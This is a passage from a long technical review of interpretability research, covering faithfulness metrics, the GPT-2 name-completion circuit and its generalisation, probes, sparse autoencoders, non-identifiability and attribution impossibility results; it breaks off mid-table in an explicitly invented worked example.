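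*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that adopted this benchmark, so teams could compare their results directly. The most effective entries included some that combined several methods and some that filtered out components with unstable effects on the model.

### Different questions, or a faulty measurement?

Shanklin and colleagues separate disagreements over what to measure from errors in measuring it. They describe a faithfulness score in terms of which inputs it compares, which result counts as favourable, and how it combines the results. The word "faithful" doesn't specify any of these, so different scores can be equally legitimate, and the choice between them should depend on what the explanation is for.

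Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with a low income or high debts, and an applicant has both. Low income is a sufficient reason for the refusal, but with a higher income the applicant would still be refused because of the debts. One sufficient reason may be enough for an auditor checking whether the lender had a valid ground. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs both reasons, so comprehensiveness is the better guide. US law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues examined one bank's proposed procedure for choosing those reasons and found that the legal setting justifies some of its choices and leaves others open.

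This kind of disagreement is harmless as long as researchers state which question they are using the score to answer. The choice between inserting zeros and inserting averages into a language model can also depend on the question. According to Miller and colleagues, zeros suit a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while averages suit one who takes that for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name.

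Other disagreements arise from measurement details that are irrelevant to any question a researcher would ask. For example, an imperceptible change to a photograph can change which saliency method ranks first, and averaging the percentages last can change how much of GPT-2's behaviour a circuit appears to retain. When a ranking depends on such details, the score is too noisy or too easily distorted to support it.

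Both kinds of disagreement make overclaiming easier, because a researcher can pick the score after seeing the results. Suppose a new method is as good as four rivals. On any one score, it has a one-in-five chance of coming first by luck. On six unrelated scores, its chance of coming first at least once is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 per cent. Real scores are partly related, which lowers this chance, but researchers can also choose each score's replacement value, order of removal and way of averaging, which raises it. A researcher who reports only the winning combination can truthfully say that the method scored highest, and readers will take this to mean that it is the most faithful.

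A method can also score well because it was designed to satisfy the measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a measure that tests whether the importance values add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and on a baseline. Integrated gradients passes this test by construction, whatever the network. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* proposes to optimise the areas under the insertion and deletion curves directly. A high score on those curves from a method built this way shows mainly that the optimisation worked.

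## Do findings hold outside the data on which they were made?

A faithfulness score applies only to the inputs used to compute it. To test how far an explanation holds beyond those inputs, researchers can change the data in four ways. The examples below use the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for".

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Examples | The same sentence frames with different names, places and objects |
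| Templates | An extra sentence between the two clauses |
| Domain | French sentences, or single letters in place of names |
| Task or model | Choosing a colour from a list, or a larger version of GPT-2 |

To use a held-out split, researchers set aside a random part of their dataset, make the finding on the rest, and check it on the part they set aside. This tests the finding only on new examples from the same templates. If every template mentions the recipient once, a million held-out prompts won't show what the model does when the recipient appears twice. The check still catches findings that depend on accidents of the sample. But the BERT neuron with three meanings would probably have passed it, because each meaning was consistent within its own corpus.

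### The circuit that completes sentences with names

The best-studied case is the GPT-2 Small circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They built their prompts from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56 logits.

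"Interpretability in the Wild" claimed that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by carrying out a simple algorithm: find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. The S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the attention of the name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

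The circuit's score of 87 per cent came from the same templates. So did a stricter test of completeness, in which the researchers removed the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compared the remaining leads for the right name:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, then compared the average lead in logits. The differences were small when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. When they searched for the worst sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's original lead. They reported that the model therefore had other ways of doing the task that the circuit left out.

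"Interpretability in the Wild" also used its circuit to make a prediction about a new template. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. With a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" inserted before the final clause, the model ranked "John" above the correct answer, "Mary", on 23.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 0.7 per cent on the original templates. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the longer prompt did not cause the errors.

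That is a success for the explanation, though the researchers concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit. The result also shows that the explanation is incomplete. On these prompts, the three-step algorithm discards both names and has nothing left to output, yet the model was still right more than three quarters of the time.

### When the circuit does better than the model

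Wang and colleagues ran only the full model on the altered prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also ran the circuit, using 200 prompts of each kind.

| Times the recipient's name appears | Model's lead (logits) | Circuit's lead (logits) | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once (original) | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
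| Twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The change that made the model perform worse had little effect on the circuit. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation of everything outside the circuit, which leaves the heads that detect repetition with input only from the second "John". Without the signal that "Mary" is also repeated, the circuit always suppresses "John" and answers correctly. In the full model, one S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much attention.

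They then looked for circuits that would explain the model's behaviour on the new prompts. Adding 10 connections from the second "Mary" gave a circuit with just under four fifths of the model's lead, and adding 20 did about as well when the name appeared three times. Both circuits kept all 26 heads. The original 110 connections made up 92 per cent of the first new circuit and 85 per cent of the second. These percentages are high partly because the new circuits were built on the old one, but a separate search on the new prompts picked out the same heads as the most important.

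Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This describes the heads fairly, since they kept their roles, but it fits the original list of connections and the algorithm less well. The list misrepresented the model on the new prompts, and the algorithm doesn't specify how to choose between two repeated names. The model seems to choose partly by word order, since it did better when "Mary" came first and one early head attended mainly to whichever name came first.

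### Mistakes on the original templates

Even when the prompt templates stay the same, an average can hide cases that the circuit fails to explain. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits make the same mistakes as the model. GPT-2 Small got only 225 of their 26,000 test prompts wrong, or 0.9 per cent.

With mean ablation, the published circuit gave the same name as the model on 99.5 per cent of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong. Overall agreement was still nearly 99 per cent, because the model was wrong on only 0.9 per cent of prompts. Since there are only two possible names, the circuit gave the right answer on the other 84.8 per cent of the model's errors. Three circuits found by automated methods reproduced between 11.4 and 41.7 per cent of the errors.

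One possible explanation is that models make mistakes when they have only a slight preference between answers, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit could change the result. Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers for which the model's preference was equally slight. This comparison shrank several of the gaps on other tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, but gaps remained for all the name circuits.

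The missing heads were a better explanation. When the researchers restored 63 combinations of head and word position to the published circuit, it reproduced 75.1 per cent of the errors in the 26,000 prompts, up from 14.2 per cent, and agreement on the correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. Random additions of a similar kind did less well, as did biasing the output. The original circuit therefore explains reasonably well how GPT-2 Small usually succeeds at this task, but it is of little use for finding out why the model fails.

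### One task, several circuits

Wang and colleagues looked for one circuit for the whole task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a task has only one. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: completing sentences with names, recalling which object is in which box, adding numbers and continuing a repeated sequence. They found a circuit for each variant separately, then tested it on related variants of the same task. They counted a test as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the related variant's own circuit by more than the sampling noise.

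| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |

These counts cover three models. In GPT-2 Small, none of the seven pairs of name variants transferred both ways.

The criterion counts any shortfall larger than the noise as a failure, so some failures look worse than they are. Others were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant and 0.27 on the variant that asked about the eighth. Even circuits that failed in both directions overlapped substantially, with a median intersection over union of 0.45. If two circuits are the same size, this means each shares about 62 per cent of its connections with the other. Two random circuits would share only about 5 per cent, because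 each circuit contained 5 per cent of the model's connections.

Using a wider range of prompts to find a circuit doesn't solve the problem. Rai and colleagues mixed addition with the box task and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The mixed circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the circuits found on each task alone. Yet those two circuits scored only −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's task. Of its connections, the mixed circuit shared 15 per cent with only the addition circuit, 55 per cent with only the box circuit and 28 per cent with both. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's two high scores could easily have reported that the model used one mechanism for both tasks.

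Two other papers from 2026 also found that circuits vary with the prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a circuit for each prompt separately. GPT-2's circuits for the name task depended strongly on the order of the two names, while Pythia-160M's were sensitive to smaller changes in wording. When they translated the task into other languages, the models reused many components, but the information passed between them was often specific to the language. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different templates trigger different circuits. It suggests using the similarity between those circuits to judge how far to trust an intervention on untested templates.

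### New models and new tasks

The name circuit has also held up outside the model where researchers found it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found in GPT-2 Medium every type of head that Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 Small. The "negative" heads in GPT-2 Small attend to all the names and lower their scores, but the one in GPT-2 Medium attended only to the second mention of "John", which helped the model get the answer right.

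*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compared the activations of six models, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen, on the name task. It removed everything that the template and the task's known variables could explain. The strongest remaining correlation between two models' activations averaged 0.65, compared with 0.29 when the prompts were shuffled. The models seem to share more than the task alone would require.

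Merullo and colleagues then studied a task that looks different from the name task. The prompt lists three objects with their colours, and the model has to give the colour of one of them. The circuits for the two tasks shared 25 of 32 heads. GPT-2 Medium was right only 49.6 per cent of the time on the colour task. Its inhibition heads seemed to be at fault, because they sent a signal against all the colours instead of just the wrong ones. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave more as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and later heads changed in the way the name circuit predicted.

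The intervention is much better evidence of reuse than the overlap, because circuits can overlap without having anything specific in common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers) for six tasks in five models. The circuits its main method found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, whereas the circuits two different methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

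They also found that removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with the second method. The shared parts were mostly MLP blocks, which Merullo and colleagues left out of their circuits, so these results don't directly undermine the 78 per cent figure. Merullo and colleagues also mention a published GPT-2 Small circuit for comparing years that has essentially nothing in common with the name circuit.

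Circuits built from smaller units had the opposite problem of being specific to a task but inconsistent across prompts. When Li and Subramani built circuits from single neurons, removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's. But only about 4 per cent of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half the prompts, compared with 89 per cent for heads and MLP blocks.

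These results also matter for methods that change a fact by locating the components a model uses to recall it and rewriting them. If the same components serve unrelated prompts, the edit may change the model's answers to those too. Li and Subramani's experiments suggest that this is a serious risk for whole components, although they switched components off, which is far cruder than editing them. A 2023 study by Hase and colleagues also found that the modules with the largest causal effect on a stored fact aren't necessarily the best ones to edit.

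*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sensibly concludes from the studies of the name circuit that researchers should assume neither that a circuit will be reused in a new setting nor that it will fail there.

### Simplified models that match until the data change

Researchers often simplify a component before they interpret it, for instance by keeping only the few directions along which its activations vary most. They then check that the simplified model still gives the same answers as the original. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the two models still agree when the inputs change.

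Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. An attention head does this by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position. The researchers took the queries and keys from 1,000 training strings, kept the directions in which these vectors varied most and discarded the rest.

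A simplified model with four dimensions agreed with the original nearly 100 per cent of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

Another simplification, which put all of a head's attention on the highest-scoring position, had the opposite fault. It matched the original model closely except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was about 75 per cent accurate and the simplified version was slightly more accurate.

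The researchers found a similar gap in transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions of these models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. One attention head seemed to copy names from earlier in the code, and simplifying it cut agreement on repeated names to 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in the other languages. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, so a change of data doesn't always matter.

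Using more varied data to choose the directions might help, but a feature can be important on unusual inputs and still vary so little that the simplification drops it. The study tested only small models and simplified one component at a time, so it doesn't show how large the problem is in today's language models. Friedman and colleagues draw a parallel with early studies of the retina, which used simple bars and grids and missed cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

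### Probes on new wording and new models

What a probe detects depends on its training data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to recognise true statements, using sentences such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". The probe might detect whether the model represents a statement as true, or only whether it represents the city and the country as belonging together. Either would give a perfect score on held-out sentences of the same form. But a probe that had learned only the association would label "Paris is not in Japan" as false, although it is true. A researcher who wants to claim that the model represents truth therefore has to test the probe on negated statements and other wordings.

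Whether a probe for harmful requests still works in a new setting depends heavily on what has changed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on base models from four families and applied them to two successors of each, a reasoning model and a chat model. The direction associated with safety had rotated by up to 35 degrees, but the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as they had in the base models.

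On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly beat a method that used only the words. Much of this advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The decision threshold also didn't carry over from one dataset to another.

The AUC, a common metric, can't show whether a probe's threshold still works on new data. It measures how often the probe scores a harmful request higher than a harmless one. Suppose harmful requests score 3 and harmless ones 1, and the researcher flags everything above 2. If the scores on a new dataset are 6 and 4, the AUC is still perfect, but the probe flags every harmless request.

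*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that, in 12 models, a direction fitted on 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples also separated the two classes on three held-out benchmarks. But the direction depended on how the researchers collected the activations. The one found from the last word of a chat prompt was nearly perpendicular to the one found by taking the highest values across all the words, and removing the first left the second almost intact. The paper therefore claims only that a probe finds a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts under one way of extracting activations, not that it isolates a unique feature of the model.

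### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

If the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) correspond to the model's own concepts, a probe built from a few of them might be more robust than one trained on raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, and the researchers repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

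For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a simple classifier to them. They compared this with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

The comparison imitates a user who tries every available method, keeps the one with the best score on validation data, and then measures it on test data. The researchers asked whether adding SAE probes to the options improves the test score. Under normal conditions, the user would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. They also gave none in a direct comparison with logistic regression when some training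 labels were wrong.

For eight tasks, the researchers also altered the test data, for example by changing the language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. They compared SAE probes only with logistic regression on this data, and the SAE probes often did worse. One possible reason is that some latents were related to the task only by accident. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight latents, one of which seemed to respond to materials for scientific experiments. When a language model ranked the latents by relevance and the researchers kept only the top one, the AUC on altered data rose by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another. The probe for a third task seemed to need all eight latents.

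An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so they can't contain any information that the activations lack. They can help a probe only by making the right pattern easier to find, and on average these SAEs didn't do that. This is evidence against using SAEs as a general replacement for simple probes, but it doesn't show that the latents are meaningless or rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. The paper cites two detailed studies, each of a single case, in which SAEs were useful. Marks and colleagues (2024) used SAE circuits to remove bias from classifiers, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs were better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing a certain type of code.

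### What does a failure to transfer show?

A claim that fails on new data may have been false from the start. If the truth probe had learned only which cities and countries go together, it never detected truth, even on the sentences where it scored perfectly. Detecting truth and matching cities to countries would produce the same scores on the old data but different scores on the new data.

The claim about the name circuit is better described as true but too broad. The circuit's heads do much the same work when both names are repeated, and most have counterparts in a larger model. But the three-step algorithm and the original list of connections apply only to prompts in which one name is repeated. A narrower claim, "GPT-2 Small completes sentences of these 15 kinds mainly by suppressing the repeated name", would have held up in all the later tests except the one on the model's errors, and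 the word "mainly" arguably allows for that result too.

The model may also use different mechanisms in different settings, in which case each circuit can be accurate for its own data. To establish this, a researcher has to show that the original circuit is less faithful on the new data, then find a circuit on the new data and show that it fails on the old. In most of the failures Rai and colleagues found, only one of the two circuits failed on the other's data, which could mean that one circuit contains the other, or that two different mechanisms share some parts.

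The test can also be misleading. Nainani and colleagues' circuit went wrong because ablation had cut off information about the second name, so they had to compare individual heads in the circuit and in the full model to see which parts of the explanation still held. A circuit that transfers well also needs to be run on an unrelated task, because it may consist of components that the model uses for nearly everything.

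## Why do the same errors return?

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that some saliency maps barely change when a network's weights are random. Seven years later, Heap and colleagues found that label scores for sparse autoencoders can be about as high on random language models as on trained ones. The two methods have little in common, so a flaw specific to one of them can't explain why the same error returned. Critics have suggested that the field has no way to eliminate false interpretations, that the evidence often fits several interpretations equally well, and that researchers treat each correction as a lesson about one method only.

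### No shared test rejects a false interpretation

Low accuracy on a shared test set soon shows that a new image classifier design has failed, even if its inventors believe it works. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas et al., 2026) argues that research on explanations has no such clear signal of progress. Benchmarks with fixed rules, such as MIB for circuits, are recent, and a good score on one doesn't prove that an explanation is right.

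Researchers also make many choices in any analysis, as with faithfulness scores, and may settle on the most attractive version without meaning to mislead anyone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares this to brain imaging, where a 2020 study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that research groups given the same data and question reached different results. If the chosen version also produces a striking picture, readers may feel that they understand the network, as Leavitt and Morcos warned.

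*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviewed papers on explainable AI from 2014 to 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, and 58 per cent included a quantitative evaluation. The anecdotal share was falling, but most papers that introduced a method and evaluated it quantitatively tested only one or two of the twelve properties on the review's list.

Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model extract the claims of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77 per cent presented new methods, and 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Fifty-six per cent claimed to test faithfulness, and 11 per cent included a user study. These figures are rough, because the researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers and agreed with 88 per cent of those they checked.

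*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found evidence from humans in only 128 of 18,254 papers (0.7 per cent). It relied on a keyword search, which may have missed many studies, and covered a much wider range of papers than the conference survey. The low figure mainly undermines claims that explanations help people, rather than claims that the explanations are faithful.

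Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. The most common approach was feature attribution, which 24 used. When asked why they chose their method, 18 cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 16 cited popularity, and only 10 cited rigorous research. Eight either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Even so, 26 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly.

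The sample is small, and the survey doesn't show how many people still used methods that had failed a test. But people who choose a method because it is popular and well documented can easily keep using it after the evidence no longer supports it. The stakes can be high. Madsen and colleagues cite reports that companies use post-hoc explanations when assessing loans and insurance risks.

These habits help explain why weak methods stay in use, but they don't fully explain why errors return in papers that do measure something. For example, the label scores that failed on random transformers were quantitative, and researchers had computed them on held-out text.

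### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* looks for a cause in the evidence and separates four problems that critics often group as fragility.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or a missing statistical correction | A correlation found by testing many directions |
| Misspecification | No explanation of the permitted kind fits well | A linear description of something the network represents non-linearly |
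| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | The 85 perfect circuits in one XOR network |
| Mismatch between quantity and claim | The researcher measures one thing and reports another | A probe's accuracy reported as what the network computes |

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and comparisons with random networks expose many mismatches. According to the paper, non-identifiability is the deepest of the four problems.

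To define it, the paper treats an explanation as a simpler model that answers questions about the network, such as what the output would be with a certain unit switched off. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The researcher decides which questions to ask and which kinds of explanation to consider. If even the best explanation has a large error, the kind of explanation is wrong for the network. If exactly one explanation has the smallest error, the task is identifiable. If several incompatible explanations tie, asking the same questions on more data won't separate them.

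One of the two sources of ties is underspecification, which means that several descriptions fit the same observations. It mainly affects methods that only observe, such as probes and SAEs. In a 2025 study that Lin and Liu describe, Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the latents in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. That result alone could mean that the smaller SAE was too small to include them. But latents in the larger SAE could also be broken down into combinations of latents from the smaller one, which makes it harder to say that either SAE contains the model's basic concepts.

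Overdetermination means the network has several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects methods that intervene on the network. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described a "hydra effect", in which removing an important component changes little because other components compensate.

### Two pathways to the same answer

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows overdetermination in a tiny network. The input X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either unit is 1. Y therefore always equals X, and either unit alone would be enough to produce this result.

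To test a circuit, the researcher sets every unit outside it to 0 and compares the circuit's output with the network's. The researcher can also force a unit to 1 and observe the effect. If a circuit leaves out that unit, its output does not change. The table gives the share of inputs on which each circuit is wrong.

| Circuit | No intervention | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | p | 1 | 1 |
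| A only | 0 | 0 | 1 − p |
| B only | 0 | 1 − p | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without an intervention, three circuits are perfect. A and B play identical roles, so no rule that treats them alike, including a preference for the smallest circuit, can choose between them. The accurate report at this stage is that either pathway is enough.

Forcing A to 1 makes the network output 1 every time. The circuit with only B still outputs X, so it is wrong whenever X is 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both units. Adding questions can rule out perfect explanations but never add any, so a researcher can't make a task identifiable by asking fewer questions.

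The example was easy to solve because its designers knew where the two pathways were. In a large network, redundant pathways may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them. The paper concludes that the most common interpretability tasks are not identifiable. The evidence for this conclusion is strongest in networks small enough to search completely, and the conclusion remains an inference for large models.

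### What attribution scores leave open

For some attribution methods, there is a proof. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether someone who sees only a feature's score can tell how the output would respond to a change in that feature. They consider methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for a baseline:

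Σ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes under study. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way within that range and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the assumption about models.

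Suppose a user wants to decide between two behaviours, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls. Specificity is the worst-case probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of correctly rejecting it. For any decision rule based only on the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves equality, with 0.5 for each, so no such rule is guaranteed to beat guessing.

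The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and bends the model further away until the score takes any value one likes. With a single feature u, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness forces the score to equal f(1) − f(0). Four models show the consequence:

| Output for u from 0 to 0.5 | Output for u above 0.5 | Score | Effect of raising u slightly from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
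| u | u | 1 | Output rises |
| 3u | 2 − u | 1 | Output falls |
| 2u | 1 | 1 | None |
| −u | u − 1 | 0 | Output rises |

A positive score therefore doesn't mean that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose authors interpreted near-zero Shapley values as showing that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. Their warning is reasonable, but the theorem may not strictly cover this case, because it applies only to features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies a criterion or drops it.

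A worst-case result could be harmless if the bad cases were rare. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used each attribution method's scores to predict the effect of changing a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was about as accurate as guessing, though predicting the effect of changing a single pixel is a severe test.

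The theorem does not cover every case. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. For a small enough change, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. A user can also change the feature and run the model again. In one example with ten pixels and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity more than 90 per cent of the time with no false alarms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore overstates the result when it cites the theorem as showing that "no attribution method" satisfies intuitive requirements across broad classes of models.

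*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims a related result for correlated features. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models may rely on different ones, so no complete ranking can be both faithful and stable. This matters more for learning which features are important in the data than for explaining one particular model.

Non-identifiability explains how a careful researcher can reach a wrong conclusion that still scores highly, but not why researchers leave out baselines. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that several comparisons with randomised networks need no more than a single run of the model, so difficulty doesn't justify omitting them.

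### Did corrections stay with one method?

The same paper observes that researchers introduced many of the remedies separately, including weaker probes, cross-validation for SAEs and random baselines. Lin and Liu argue that the field treats each failure as a problem with one technique, when it should have learned to state its assumptions in advance. They audited ten well-known papers on model internals. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, and five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without stating what else had to be true. Only two clearly separated the score from the causal claim, and both were written mainly to criticise existing methods.

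This is weak evidence about the field. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, one person coded them, and the audit misidentifies the one-layer transformer studied by Bricken and colleagues as GPT-2. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether the full papers have one.

Some researchers have clearly applied lessons from earlier work. Bau and colleagues compared units with random rotations in 2017, before the best-known failures of saliency maps. Bricken and colleagues compared their SAE with one trained on a random transformer in 2023. Korznikov and colleagues borrowed the title and idea of the 2018 sanity checks. Joshi and colleagues credit earlier interpretability researchers with identifying many of the problems they describe.

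In the Bricken comparison, the SAE passed the control on a one-layer model, but the result did not extend to larger models. This suggests that researchers can apply an earlier lesson to a new method and still overclaim if they assume that one successful check holds for every model.

### Better methods and definite algorithms

Some researchers expect better methods to remove these faults, and changing the method can help. For example, replacing guided backpropagation with the plain gradient eliminates a saliency map that does not depend on the model's weights. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improvements so far were statistical remedies, though they were not described that way. A new method also needs the same comparisons before anyone can know that it is better.

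Moshkovitz and colleagues consider a more ambitious version of this view, that theory will follow practice as it did in deep learning. They reply that deep learning could advance without theory because its methods measurably worked. They mainly criticize methods claimed to help users, and they exempt research done only to understand models scientifically.

Others hold that a network implements a definite algorithm and therefore cannot have many equally good explanations. The two-pathway network partly supports this view, since it has a definite structure that further interventions recover. But someone who believes in a true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out, so identifiability matters at least as much to them. Some disputes may have no definite answer, such as which logic gate a neuron in the XOR study implemented.

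### The case for looking before measuring

Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, object to the assumption that more measurement means more rigour. Researchers in mature sciences can test hypotheses against each other because they know which ones are plausible. Interpretability researchers don't yet agree on whether "features" are the right way to think about a model. A nineteenth-century physicist comparing explanations of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics, so even a careful comparison would not have found the right one.

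They also warn that a single number can leave out most of what matters. Researchers may measure something precisely without knowing whether it tracks the property they care about. In their own team's work on dictionary learning, the summary statistics for one technique looked promising, and the team discovered that they were misleading only after inspecting the features.

Olah and Jermyn propose looking for a "signal of structure" instead of statistical significance. By this they mean a pattern too complex to be noise or an artefact of the instrument. Their main example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope. The cells would have been a discovery even if Hooke had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and not reported them. Olah and Jermyn give the weights between curve detectors as another example.

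This is a good defence of selected examples as evidence that something exists. It gives much less support to claims about how common a pattern is or what it means, and Olah and Jermyn accept that people could still disagree about how to interpret the curve-detector weights. They also require that the structure not come from another source, such as the photograph itself, a condition that comes from the history of saliency maps.

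That condition is hard to check by eye. Researchers needed a control to discover that random directions in BERT produce patterns as clear as those of its neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands because such work generates hypotheses instead of testing them. The exemption covers a researcher who reports a striking pattern and guesses at its meaning, but it no longer applies if the researcher then presents the guess as an established mechanism.

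## What evidence would a well-supported claim need?

Suppose a researcher browsing the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds one whose twenty top-activating passages all come from contracts and court judgments. The researcher can reasonably guess, without running a control experiment, that the latent may have something to do with law. But the twenty passages can't support a finding that the latent represents legal language.

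### An audit with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented.

Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to state concrete outcomes for and against a hypothesis before testing it. For example, the claim that a latent "represents legal language" is too vague to test, so the researcher turns it into predictions that can fail separately. The latent should be active on most legal passages and few others, whatever words the passages use. Random networks should not contain an equally good latent. Switching the latent off should make the model worse at legal tasks.

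The latent is active on 10,000 of a million passages of web text, with activations up to 10. The researcher decides in advance to count activations above 3 as strong. Without seeing the activations, two readers then mark the legal passages in a random sample from each band.

| Activation (invented data) | Passages in the band | Legal passages in a sample of 50 |
|---|---|---|
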